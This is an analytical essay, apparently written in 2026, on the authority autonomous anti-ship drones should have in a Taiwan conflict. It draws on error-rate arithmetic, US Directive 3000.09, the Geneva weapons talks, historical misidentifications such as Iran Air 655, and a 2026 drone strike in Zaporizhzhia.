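Commercial shipping continued in the Black Sea during the naval war between Russia and Ukraine. From August 2022, cargo ships sailed from Ukrainian ports under an agreement with Russia. After Russia withdrew from the agreement, they used a corridor that Ukraine opened in August 2023. By then Ukraine had pushed Russian warships away from its coast, so the merchant ships and the main targets of Ukraine's drone boats were mostly in different parts of the sea. This supports confining the drones to a small area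 more than it supports attacking every ship in a large one.

### Deliberate attacks on merchant ships

JMIC counted 177 incidents in the Gulf region between 1 March and 8 November. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, uses a stricter count and had confirmed 68 by late August, with at least 20 seafarers or port workers killed, according to Oman Observer's *Six months of war* (2026). Neither number measures how often ships were mistakenly identified.

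Where the attacker is known, the attack was often deliberate. Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned they would target ships in the strait, as MarineLink's *How Many Ships have been Attacked in the Gulf* (2026) records. In April the Guards seized or attacked at least three merchant ships, claiming the ships lacked permits and had tampered with their navigation systems, according to PortCalls' *IMO calls for immediate halt to attacks on commercial ships* (2026). American forces blockading Iran say they have disabled five vessels that refused to comply. In each case the attackers knew the ship was a merchant vessel, so better recognition would not have protected it.

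Other cases are harder to classify. *Gulf Ship Attacks Show No Pattern of Western Targeting* (Schuler, 2026) reports that JMIC found no pattern of Western ownership among the ships attacked in the first two weeks. The attackers may not have cared whose ships they hit, or may not have known. Mines are the weapons most like the drones of the outer layer, since a simple mine does not distinguish between ships. The Revolutionary Guards claimed in November that mines had damaged three tankers on routes they had not authorised, but nobody has verified this.

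These attacks also help explain why Hormuz emptied. Shipowners stayed away because someone was willing to hit merchant ships. A defender who announced that drones would sink anything in the zone might clear it the same way, which would help make the policy's first premise true. The policy would then depend on threatening the merchant ships it is meant to spare.

### Neutral ships, coerced crews and rescuers

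Neutral merchant ships have no part in the invasion, and sinking them could also harm Taiwan. Semenchenko and colleagues observe that in wargames Taiwan's survival repeatedly depends on whether the United States and Japan intervene, and sinking a Japanese cargo ship could put that help at risk. A weapon whose radar locks on to any ship would also attack an American destroyer coming to Taiwan's aid. Pettyjohn and Campbell avoid this problem by planning for Taiwan to fight alone, but Taiwan is unlikely to want weapons that would keep its allies out.

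The crews of requisitioned ships may have had no choice about sailing. A defender can reply that their ships carry troops, and that conscripts on a landing ship may not have chosen to be there either. This argument is convincing for a ferry loaded with tanks, whatever its exact legal status. It is weaker for a fishing boat that China has ordered to sail beside the fleet to confuse the drones, and it does not apply to a boat that failed to get away.

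Rescue vessels head towards damaged ships while others leave. On 5 March two missiles reportedly struck a tug near Hormuz as it tried to tow an abandoned merchant ship that had already been hit, according to Shipping Telegraph. It is unclear whether the attackers recognised the tug, but drones told to attack any ship would attack a rescue vessel even if their sensors worked perfectly. Pauses between waves of attacks would give rescuers some time, but they would also give the fleet time to recover. Pettyjohn and Campbell want attacks to come together or in quick succession to overwhelm the fleet's defences.

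### Warnings, time limits and waiting for the fleet

Supporters of the policy can partly answer this objection by attaching conditions, such as a public warning that lets neutral ships leave. But warnings work slowly. On the first day of the Iran war, JMIC (2026) reported radio messages announcing restrictions on the strait and noted that they had no recognised legal force, and ships kept crossing. Some crews will not hear a warning through the jamming, and others will have engine trouble or nowhere safe to go. A drone that attacks on contact cannot radio a ship to ask why it ignored an order, as a human operator could.

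A marked lane gives ships a way out. In June, JMIC (2026) told crews they could use a southern route through Hormuz with AIS, radar, lights and radio on, and 33 of the 78 ships that crossed on 24 June took a lane close to the Omani coast. Most ships avoided that lane after attacks on shipping in early July, according to Commanay and Pheby (2026). A lane is only useful if neither side attacks the ships in it. Near Taiwan, a drone without GPS might also drift into the lane and attack the first ship it found.

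Time limits are easier to enforce. The Strait of Hormuz was nearly empty within a week and stayed that way for months, so an order lasting a few hours or days could expire well before much traffic returned. Attack drones run out of fuel quickly in any case, but mines can stay active after the order expires, and Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to decide early on laying mines. An order to attack everything would need a separate limit for them, such as a timer that disarms them.

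Waiting for the fleet to sail before launching the drones does the most to protect civilians. It prevents launches during Chinese exercises and false alarms, and ensures that many enemy ships are present when the drones arrive. It also barely weakens the defence, since Pettyjohn and Campbell already plan to begin the attacks when the fleet crosses, and the sensors that locate the fleet could confirm that it has sailed. Combined with a short time limit and a small area, this makes a fairly strong case for wide authority during the crossing, but a much weaker one for the whole strait or the rest of the war.

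Semenchenko and colleagues note that many analysts think China is more likely to blockade Taiwan or use other pressure than to invade. In a blockade there may be no invasion fleet to attack, and warships and merchant ships share the water for weeks or months. Chronicle.lu (2026) reports that 30 commodity vessels passed through the Bab el-Mandeb strait in a single weekend after Yemen's Houthi movement had declared a blockade on Saudi Arabia. The American blockade of Iran had turned back 147 vessels by November, and someone had to deal with each one in turn. Some of the merchant ships near a blockaded Taiwan would be trying to bring it food and fuel, and drones sent to attack every ship would sink those too.

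## The case for widening authority as measured performance improves

A defender of Taiwan could vary the scope of authority with the kind of conflict. During an invasion, the commander could let drones attack landing ships near the beach but keep them out of the rest of the strait until they recognise ships better. During a blockade, the commander could allow no autonomous attacks. On this view, commanders give a weapon authority for particular targets in particular situations, then widen or withdraw it based on the weapon's record.

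The earlier formula for the highest acceptable false-attack rate, f, shows how good the record would have to be for different levels of traffic and different stakes. In the table, the drones have a hit rate of 90%. The blockade figures, invented like the others, assume that attacking a civilian ship is 50 times as bad as attacking a warship is good, because such an attack could turn a standoff into a war.

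| Situation | Enemy ships | Civilian ships | C/V | Highest acceptable f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the invasion fleet | 40 | 10 | 9 | 40% |
| Whole strait, during an invasion | 40 | 960 | 9 | 0.42% |
| Waters around a blockaded Taiwan | 10 | 490 | 50 | 0.037% |

Drones with an f of 2% qualify only for the box. If engineers cut f to 0.4%, the commander could extend the drones' authority to the whole strait. If enemy deception then pushed f up to 1%, the commander would have to restrict them to the box again. To qualify for the blockade, the drones could mistake no more than about one civilian ship in 2,700 for an enemy.

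### Who approves an American autonomous weapon

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already ties approval to particular uses. Unless an autonomous weapon falls into an exempt category, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

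Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles against incoming objects while an operator supervises, and those that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. A warship's close-in gun would therefore not need the review, but drones that search a strait for ships would.

Before development, the officials check that the weapon will follow the Directive's rule on breaking off attacks, and that its targeting logic accounts for risks to non-targets. They also want a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need test results from realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Someone must also monitor it for changes in its surroundings, data or use. The tests must be stricter where a mistaken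 attack would do more harm.

The weapon needs a new review at both stages if the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. If they had approved the drones for use against two classes of landing ship off a beach, for example, a regional commander would need new approval before sending them after every vessel longer than 50 metres in the strait.

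Measured performance still plays a smaller part than this view would give it. The Directive sets no error rate at which a fielded weapon loses its approval. Its central requirement is that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. Just Security reports that American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, since the right level depends on the circumstances. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same test results meet the requirement.

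The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. An invasion of Taiwan would surely count, so drones that had not passed in peacetime might get wide authority with little examination. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent, and notes that the Directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones. The 2023 revision imposed no major new limits, according to advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023). They thought its main achievement was to turn a vague process from 2012 into steps officials could follow.

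The Directive also governs only American forces. If Taiwan bought American drones, Washington would review the sale under its technology-transfer rules, but Taiwan's commanders would write their own orders.

### The order to rewrite the Directive

The 2023 text stayed in force through 2025. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the 90-day update, also calls for a review every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. It dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so newer rules may have replaced those described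 above.

A yearly review suits a policy that follows performance, because recognition software can change a good deal in a year. But the memorandum also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and a review under that instruction could widen authority even if the weapons had not improved. The White House asked for standard methods of testing military AI within 120 days, a month after the new Directive was due, so officials would have to set the weapons' authority before agreeing on how to measure their performance.

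The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, NDTV reports. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. In response to the report, a Pentagon official insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

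### Limits written before launch

The United States built weapons with this kind of limited authority decades ago. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, explains that designers stored a library of target signatures in each weapon, which would not attack anything that failed to match. They also restricted the area and length of the search.

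The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it used radar to search the area the ship could have reached since launch. The navy never fired it in combat. A later weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), hunted for missile launchers on land. It could fly about 110 kilometres and search about 160 square kilometres, roughly a ninth of the circle where the landing ships in the earlier example might be after 45 minutes. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of mistaken attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A radio link would have let an operator step in, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

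LOCAAS is one case in which officials withheld authority because of the risk. Work uses this history to argue that the American armed forces can be trusted with more autonomy, and proposes seven principles for combat use that would preserve human judgement and responsibility. He cites eight decades of experience with weapons that find their own way to a target, but most of it comes from weapons sent against targets that a person had chosen. The two weapons meant to search an area for ships or launchers were never used in combat, so they provide no combat evidence for widening authority.

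Such a record could begin with the "crawl-walk-run" approach that Larry Lewis suggests in a study for the research organisation CNA (2018). Armed forces would first use autonomous weapons where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as underwater, learn from the results, and only then consider harder settings. The drones might start in the box and move to the strait after several successful operations. If they had never encountered a ferry, those successes would be little evidence of how they would treat one, so each wider setting would need its own trials.

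Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, proposed in 2023 that commanders write "advance control directives". She took the idea from medicine, where patients record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide for themselves. Commanders would deliberate beforehand, with time to take legal advice, and record what a weapon may do in circumstances too fast or too drawn-out for people to follow closely. For the strait, a directive might name the two classes of landing ship, the box and the hour, along with the evidence of accuracy that the commander relied on. Investigators could later see who had accepted which risk. However, a drone whose communications are jammed cannot ask anyone what an unclear directive means, whereas doctors can ask a patient's family.

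The commander could also load several sets of limits and switch between them by short coded command as a crisis changes. One command would release the drones from the box into the wider strait once the fleet sailed, and another would restrain them if talks began. Jamming could block either command, so it matters which limits the drones start with. If they start with tight limits and miss the command to loosen them, some enemy ships get through, but if they start with loose limits and miss the command to tighten them, they may sink ships after a ceasefire. Starting with tight limits is safer for civilians, and it would be safer still if any wider authority lapsed after an hour unless someone renewed it. Both measures would weaken the defense most when jamming is heaviest.

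### Authority in a blockade

According to the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* (2025), American leaders would probably not use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and would instead limit such systems to gathering intelligence or laying advanced smart mines. The paper cites the risk of escalation and the difficulty of seeing how advanced AI models reach their decisions.

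The report considers these weapons necessary for defending Taiwan where jamming makes communication impossible, though it estimated in 2025 that suitable ones were at least five years away. Its forecast for a blockade is based largely on the stakes. As the table above shows, the same drone can be good enough for an invasion but far from good enough for a blockade.

Enemy ships would also be harder to define. The Belfer Center expects China to rely on its coast guard, maritime safety agency and maritime militia and to stay short of open fighting. It is a political question whether a coast guard cutter that turns back a grain ship is a target, and the answer might change overnight. Better recognition software would identify the cutter but would not settle whether to attack it.

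The mines fit this reasoning less well. They too select which ship to attack, and they may stay in the water long after the politics have changed. Leaders may tolerate them because a mine stays where someone put it, or simply because navies are used to them, a reason unrelated to measured performance.

### No worse than people

If an autonomous weapon's authority depends on its measured performance, someone must decide what level of performance is enough. One popular standard is that the weapon should make no more mistaken attacks than people would in the same situation. Supporters argue that demanding perfection would leave the job to people even when they make more mistakes than the weapon.

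The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for this standard. He argues that a machine need not protect itself, so it can wait until it is surer before firing. It also does not panic or want revenge, and it need not ignore information that contradicts what it expected to see. Arkin has not claimed that existing machines are good enough, and he has supported a moratorium until they can meet the standard. His point about self-protection applies well at sea. The crew of a patrol boat may shoot at an approaching vessel because waiting could kill them. If a drone is destroyed while waiting, its side loses only money and one chance to hit the fleet.

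According to Lewis's CNA study, about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from troops mistaking civilians for combatants. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. A helicopter crew fired on a convoy carrying women and children because they thought they were preventing an attack. Soldiers also misidentify one another. Friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties during the major combat of the 2003 Iraq war.

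Lewis also argues that if autonomous weapons made fewer mistaken attacks than the alternatives, using them might count as a "feasible precaution" under the laws of war. Armed forces must take such precautions to spare civilians, so a commander who kept to the less accurate method would have to justify that choice.

Lewis's main conclusion is more modest than Arkin's, though. He argues that a person at the trigger is not enough protection, which does not mean that a machine should replace that person. From 2009, NATO-led forces in Afghanistan planned more thoroughly, including by studying normal civilian activity in an area before operating there. Lewis finds that civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. A navy could do the same by mapping ferry timetables and fishing grounds long before a war, whether a person or a machine later chose the targets.

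### Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain authorised two missiles.

The ship's Aegis combat system had measured the aircraft's height correctly. The U.S. Navy's investigation found from the recorded data that the airliner was climbing, although crew members had reported it descending towards the ship. The crew misread the evidence, and a person decided to fire. The equipment did not help them much, because the large displays in the control room left out altitude and somebody had to read it from a smaller screen.

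Work blames the commanders' mental overload and thinks that better automation to combine and process the data for them might have prevented the attack. This is plausible, since software that compared the climb with an attacking fighter's usual approach, or the flight with the airline timetable, could have raised doubt in time. But this is an argument for giving the captain better software to advise him. A machine programmed to fire on any unidentified aircraft that came too close would have killed the same 290 people.

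In the Patriot cases of 2003, machines made the first mistake. On 23 March, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The soldiers believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. They accepted the software's classification and fired.

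On 2 April, Patriot units mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and two Patriot missiles killed its pilot. According to Scharre's later book, *Army of None*, an officer had ordered the launchers made ready but had not ordered them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, and it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

Lewis's CNA study lists the shooting down of the navy jet among its examples of fallible human judgement, while the Defense Science Board put much of the blame for the Patriot cases on largely automatic operation. Both descriptions are fair, since soldiers chose the mode and gave the order, but software mistook an aeroplane for a missile. Counting the case as a human error rather than a machine error makes machines look better compared with people.

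Patriot and Aegis also show a weakness in the Directive's exemptions. The Directive exempts an operator-supervised system from senior review if it defends a base or a crewed ship against sudden attack by aircraft or missiles, whatever its past errors. The operator's supervision is supposed to make up for the missing review, but it did not prevent the soldiers supervising a Patriot from shooting down the Tornado.

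### Comparing machines with which people?

The "no worse than people" standard requires a human error rate, which hardly anyone knows. In the data from Afghanistan, half of civilian casualties came from mistaken identity, but we can't work out from that how often soldiers misidentify civilians. We would also need to count the times soldiers looked at a civilian and correctly held their fire, which armies seldom record. The data also concern people on land, and a naval officer identifying a ferry by radar has different information and usually more time.

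CNA's study recommends comparing how often autonomous and other weapons make mistaken attacks. Navies could begin in exercises by giving the same sensor recordings to operators and to the drones' software. They could use statistics to work out how many recordings they need, but commanders might not believe the results.

They would also have to choose which people to compare the weapon with. A patrol crew that can call a ship by radio, circle it and check its papers is much harder to beat than a tired operator with ten seconds to decide. A manufacturer who tested only against the tired operator could therefore claim success with a rather poor weapon. Better procedures can improve human performance further, as they did in Afghanistan.

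Supporters of the standard can answer that an autonomous weapon should be compared with whatever the commander would otherwise do. In a jammed strait, a patrol crew may not be an option, and the alternatives might be firing a missile at an old position, laying a minefield, or letting the ship pass. This answer seems right, but it changes the standard. A drone could then be acceptable because the only other weapon was worse, even if a person with a working video link would have made far fewer mistakes. A navy would also have an incentive to neglect jam-resistant links, since better ones would raise the standard that its autonomous weapons have to meet.

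### Averages and repeated errors

Even a fair comparison of averages can mislead. Suppose the strait contains 940 fishing boats with four people aboard each and 20 ferries with 300 each. Human operators misidentify 3% of both. The drones are excellent with fishing boats and misidentify only one in a thousand, but they take every ferry for a landing ship. If each ship is checked once and every misidentified ship is attacked, the invented figures come out like this:

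| | Human operators | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing boats attacked | 28 | 1 |
| Ferries attacked | 0.6 | 20 |
| Average false-attack rate | 3% | 2.2% |
| People aboard the ships attacked | about 290 | about 6,000 |

The drones pass the test on average but endanger about twenty times as many people. A navy can avoid this by comparing error rates for each type of ship and giving the most weight to the types that carry many people. If the drones fail the test on ferries, the commander can keep them away from ferry routes and still use them where the only civilian vessels are fishing boats. This works only for the types of ship that someone thought to test. A hospital ship or a rescue vessel might appear so rarely in the data that nobody notices the drones cannot recognise it.

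Drones running the same software may also repeat an error across the whole force, as the earlier arithmetic showed, while one operator's mistake need not spread to the next ship. But people share errors too. Crews who have heard the same warning about disguised landing ships may all become too quick to fire at ferries, and the crew of the Vincennes reinforced one another's belief that they faced a fighter. Once engineers find a fault in shared software, they can correct it in every drone much faster than a navy can retrain thousands of operators.

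A correction helps only if it arrives before the next attack. This is another reason to launch the drones in small groups, though small groups would also be easier for the fleet's gunners to stop.

Following the rules is not a sufficient test of performance either. Lewis's CNA study cites early research in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary ones without ever being legally at fault. They obeyed the traffic rules but did not anticipate other people's bad driving. A drone might likewise apply its target profile correctly and still sink a merchant ship whose frightened captain had switched off the lights and joined the edge of a convoy. Navies should therefore count all the civilian ships attacked, including those that matched the target profile.

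### Who reports the mistakes

Armed forces sometimes withdraw authority after errors, as the U.S. Army did with Patriot's automatic mode. The evidence was hard to miss in that case, because the army had lost contact with friendly aircraft whose crews it knew by name.

In a jammed strait, evidence of a mistaken attack may never reach the commander. A drone that mistakes a ferry for a landing ship and explodes cannot send back its video, and the commander may record the attack as a success. The false-attack rate in the navy's files would then be lower than the real one, and the commander might widen the drones' authority because of attacks that should have ended it. This is a serious difficulty for the approach, because the same jamming that hides the drones' mistakes creates the need for autonomous weapons.

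Other sources could fill part of the gap. Satellites and observation drones can photograph wrecks, survivors can testify, and ferry companies know which ships failed to arrive. A second drone could follow some of the attackers, store its video and fly home. This takes hours or days, and the landing might be over by then. Until the results came in, a cautious commander would keep the drones inside the box, where even an f of 2% endangers few civilian ships.

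## The case for a human decision on each target

Even in the box, where the drones would seldom hit a civilian ship, the commander would not know which ships they would attack. Some critics think a person should have to approve each target, however good the drones' record is. Others would accept some autonomous attacks but ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Their case is partly about mistakes, which better drones would make less often, and partly about responsibility and dignity, where better accuracy may not help.

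### The proposed bans and the 2026 conference

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or that directly target people, and to restrict all others. A News reports that it repeated this call in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban weapons that target people, along with those that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

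Predictability and control usually go together, but a weapon can have one without the other. A moored mine is fairly predictable, since the navy that laid it knows where it is and what sets it off, but nobody can stop it from sinking a ferry. A drone with new recognition software may behave unpredictably even while an operator watches its video and can call it off. Predictability is also easier to test than "meaningful human control", which, as Douer and Meyer point out, people interpret in different and sometimes contradictory ways.

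The commander's drones are aimed at ships, so a ban on directly targeting people would probably not cover them, even with hundreds of people aboard. An hour-long attack on two classes of landing ship inside the box might satisfy both the ICRC and the campaign. A two-day search of the whole strait would be much harder to defend. Neither proposal plainly requires a person to approve every ship, although a strict reading of "meaningful control" could. Requiring approval each time therefore goes further than the ICRC's proposal.

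States discussed the question in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Early on 21 November, the parties gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding.

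Nearly 100 countries wanted negotiations on a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 by the middle of the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the experts' mandate is to "develop" an instrument.

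The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign called the mandate "watered-down". The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most others want. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, and the campaign has suggested moving the talks to the Assembly if the convention fails, A News reports. That might produce a treaty sooner, but it would not bind countries that refused to join.

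The experts can build on a text they agreed on in early September, which describes these weapons and the limits that should apply to them, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The text was still unpublished in October.

### Judgements that better software might make

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in Afghanistan, defends human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) with an account of his own mistake. In August 2009 his platoon had been fighting for 20 hours in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

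This story seems to count against human judgement, since Ramos had air support, good communications and elite troops, and still got it wrong. He accepts that software that combined the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting the software decide. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context to work out which. Software compares the scene with patterns it has learned, and Ramos doubts that more data or computing power would enable it to understand context as soldiers do.

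But Ramos is writing about close combat on land. He allows that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. A strait full of ferries and militia boats falls between the two. A drone there doesn't have to interpret rubble or upstairs windows, but it may still have to work out why a fishing boat is sailing beside a landing ship.

Sparrow and Lucas describe similar problems for armed robots at sea. To tell an enemy frigate from a neutral one of the same class, a weapon may have to consider where the ship has been and whether it is behaving aggressively. A weapon programmed to attack only ships that are firing would avoid the problem but be far less useful. Warships might one day carry a beacon to signal their surrender to autonomous weapons. Until then, a weapon would have to recognise surrender from signal lights, flags or a change in behaviour.

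How much an autonomous system must be able to recognise depends partly on whether it counts as a weapon or a vessel. A person may launch a torpedo as long as they don't know that the target has surrendered. A large armed craft that patrols by itself is more like a warship, and firing from a warship on an enemy that has clearly surrendered is a war crime. The commander's small exploding drones are closer to torpedoes.

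Sparrow and Lucas disagree about whether machines can judge proportionality, which means weighing expected harm against military advantage. Sparrow thinks this takes an understanding of the world that machines will lack for the foreseeable future. Lucas thinks machines could eventually do it better than people, and he counts this as an important part of their promise. They agree that the calculation is usually easier at sea, but that damage to the marine environment is especially hard to estimate.

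Better software could settle that disagreement and Ramos's doubts, though advances in the best AI systems would not necessarily reach a cheap drone. According to Hindustan Times, a program trained to recognise a single class of object can run on a consumer circuit board, which is enough for a drone to make the final decision by itself.

### Responsibility and dignity

Whether accuracy is enough depends on what the rules of war are for. Sparrow and Lucas describe two views. If the rules exist to protect civilians' rights, a weapon that harms no more civilians than people would is acceptable, and once it does better than people, using it may be a duty. But if the rules are demands on the person who decides to kill, no autonomous weapon can meet them, because nobody is making a decision when it attacks. They leave the question open and say they may disagree with each other about it.

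The second view needs some refinement, because an officer who fires a torpedo also makes the decision before the weapon hits. But the officer has chosen a particular ship, while a commander who launches the drones has chosen a description of the target and accepted some probability of error. If a drone then sinks a ferry, the commander can explain why the risk seemed acceptable, but nobody can explain why that ferry seemed to be an enemy, because nobody thought about it. After the shooting in Khowst, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

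A supporter of autonomous weapons can answer that commanders should take responsibility for the whole operation in advance. A commander who answers for all forty attacks might be more careful than an operator who answers for approving one. Requiring approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. Douer and Meyer warn that when a system fails, an operator who had little real influence may still face legal liability and self-blame. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

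I find it more convincing to hold the commander responsible for the order than to demand an approver for its own sake.

The dignity argument is that killing people on the basis of sensor data alone is wrong, even if they are lawful targets. Stop Killer Robots calls the wider problem "digital dehumanisation". In a related point, Ramos writes that computers see arrays of pixels where a soldier sees a child or a broom.

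A drone's target profile for a landing ship does not describe the people aboard, but a crew firing at a radar contact cannot see them either. Sparrow and Lucas explain that the rules of naval war also deal mainly with vessels rather than individuals. If killing unseen people affronts their dignity, so does much of existing naval warfare. The dignity objection is stronger against small drones that target individual soldiers, which both the ICRC and the campaign want to ban outright.

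Many people may still feel that only a person should decide to kill. Sparrow and Lucas think this belief could be one reason for shipowners to avoid waters where autonomous weapons operate. Even so, they expect countries to eventually permit the weapons, as they did with submarines.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without sending radio signals. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. As one approached, its software selected what to hit, most likely the propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital, and Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, later died of their injuries.

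This account comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, as reported by Hindustan Times and by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Ukrainian investigators said that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Inside two of them they found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that sells for as little as $249. The computers were not encrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images the drones used to navigate and the code listing the kinds of object they were trained to attack.

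The evidence has gaps. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the investigators said they had examined the drone that killed the three civilians, but its wreckage does not appear in the Times article. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones. The claim that the software chose the propane tanks is inferred from what its makers had trained it to recognise. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, whose country is at war with Russia.

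Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukraine had also recently tried an autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

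The strike is poor evidence of how well autonomous weapons tell military objects from civilian ones. People chose the petrol station, and if the software then picked out the propane tanks, it recognised what its makers had trained it to recognise. The three people died because the drone could not get past a building, not because software mistook a civilian object for a military one. One strike also can't give a false-attack rate, because that requires knowing how many civilian objects the drones passed without attacking.

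A drone can identify an object perfectly without knowing whether it is a lawful target. A propane tank, for example, looks the same whether it supplies an army or a neighbourhood. A profile for a particular class of landing ship is much better in this respect, because civilians rarely sail landing ships. A profile for "any vessel longer than 50 metres" distinguishes military from civilian targets about as poorly as one for propane tanks.

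An operator watching the video might have saved the three people by steering over the building or breaking off the attack. But someone who had sent a drone to a petrol station would probably have approved an attack on its propane tanks, so a working link would have helped more with flying the drone than with choosing its target.

The investigation also shows that a rule requiring human approval would be hard to enforce. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that only steers itself to a target its operator picked can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that picks its own. The two differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final choice. The investigators could read the software in this case because it was unencrypted. They might not be able to do so after a drone sinks a ferry in the strait, because its computer may be in pieces on the seabed.

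### How much approval adds

Approval is worth little if the operator always agrees with the software. Douer and Meyer's ResQu model, short for "responsibility quantification", measures how much an operator influences the outcome. The operator's share is

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Y is the software's classification of a ship and Z is whether the system attacks it. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for an even chance between two. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once we know how the software classed the ship. If the operator always follows the software, nothing remains uncertain and the share is zero. If the classification tells us nothing about what the operator will do, the share is 100%.

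The drones in the earlier example class 90% of enemy ships and 2% of civilian ships as enemy. Before each attack, an operator checks the target on video, where 90% of enemy ships and 10% of civilian ships look like enemies. The operator is worse than the software at recognising civilian ships. Suppose that the software and the operator err independently, that the operator makes the best possible use of both the software's classification and the video, and that attacking a civilian ship is nine times as bad as attacking an enemy ship is good.

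As calculated earlier, the evidence in the box must favour "enemy" by at least 2.25 to 1. When the software classes a ship as an enemy, that alone gives 45 to 1. If the ship looks civilian on the video, the ratio falls by a factor of nine, to 5 to 1, which is still enough. If the software classes the ship as civilian, the evidence falls short even when the ship looks like an enemy on the video. The operator should therefore follow the software every time, and the operator's share is zero.

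The software's classification is not enough by itself to meet the threshold of 216 to 1 for the whole strait, so every attack there depends on the operator. If the video supports the classification, the evidence rises to 405 to 1.

| | Enemy ships attacked | Civilian ships attacked | Correct-attack share | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, with or without operator | 36 | 0.2 | over 99% | 0% |
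| Whole strait, software alone | 36 | 19 | 65% | 0% |
| Whole strait, with operator | 32 | 2 | 94% | 24% |

The operator's share in the strait is only 24%, largely because the software rules out most ships without the operator. Yet requiring the operator's approval prevents nine in ten of the attacks on civilian ships, and also prevents about four attacks on enemy ships. Someone less accurate than the software can still give a very useful second opinion, as long as they make different mistakes.

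A high share, on the other hand, can come from bad decisions, because ResQu measures how much influence the operator has, whether or not it does any good. If the operator in the box vetoed every ship that looked civilian on the video, the share would rise to about 37%, but the drones would spare roughly 20 enemy ships for every civilian ship saved.

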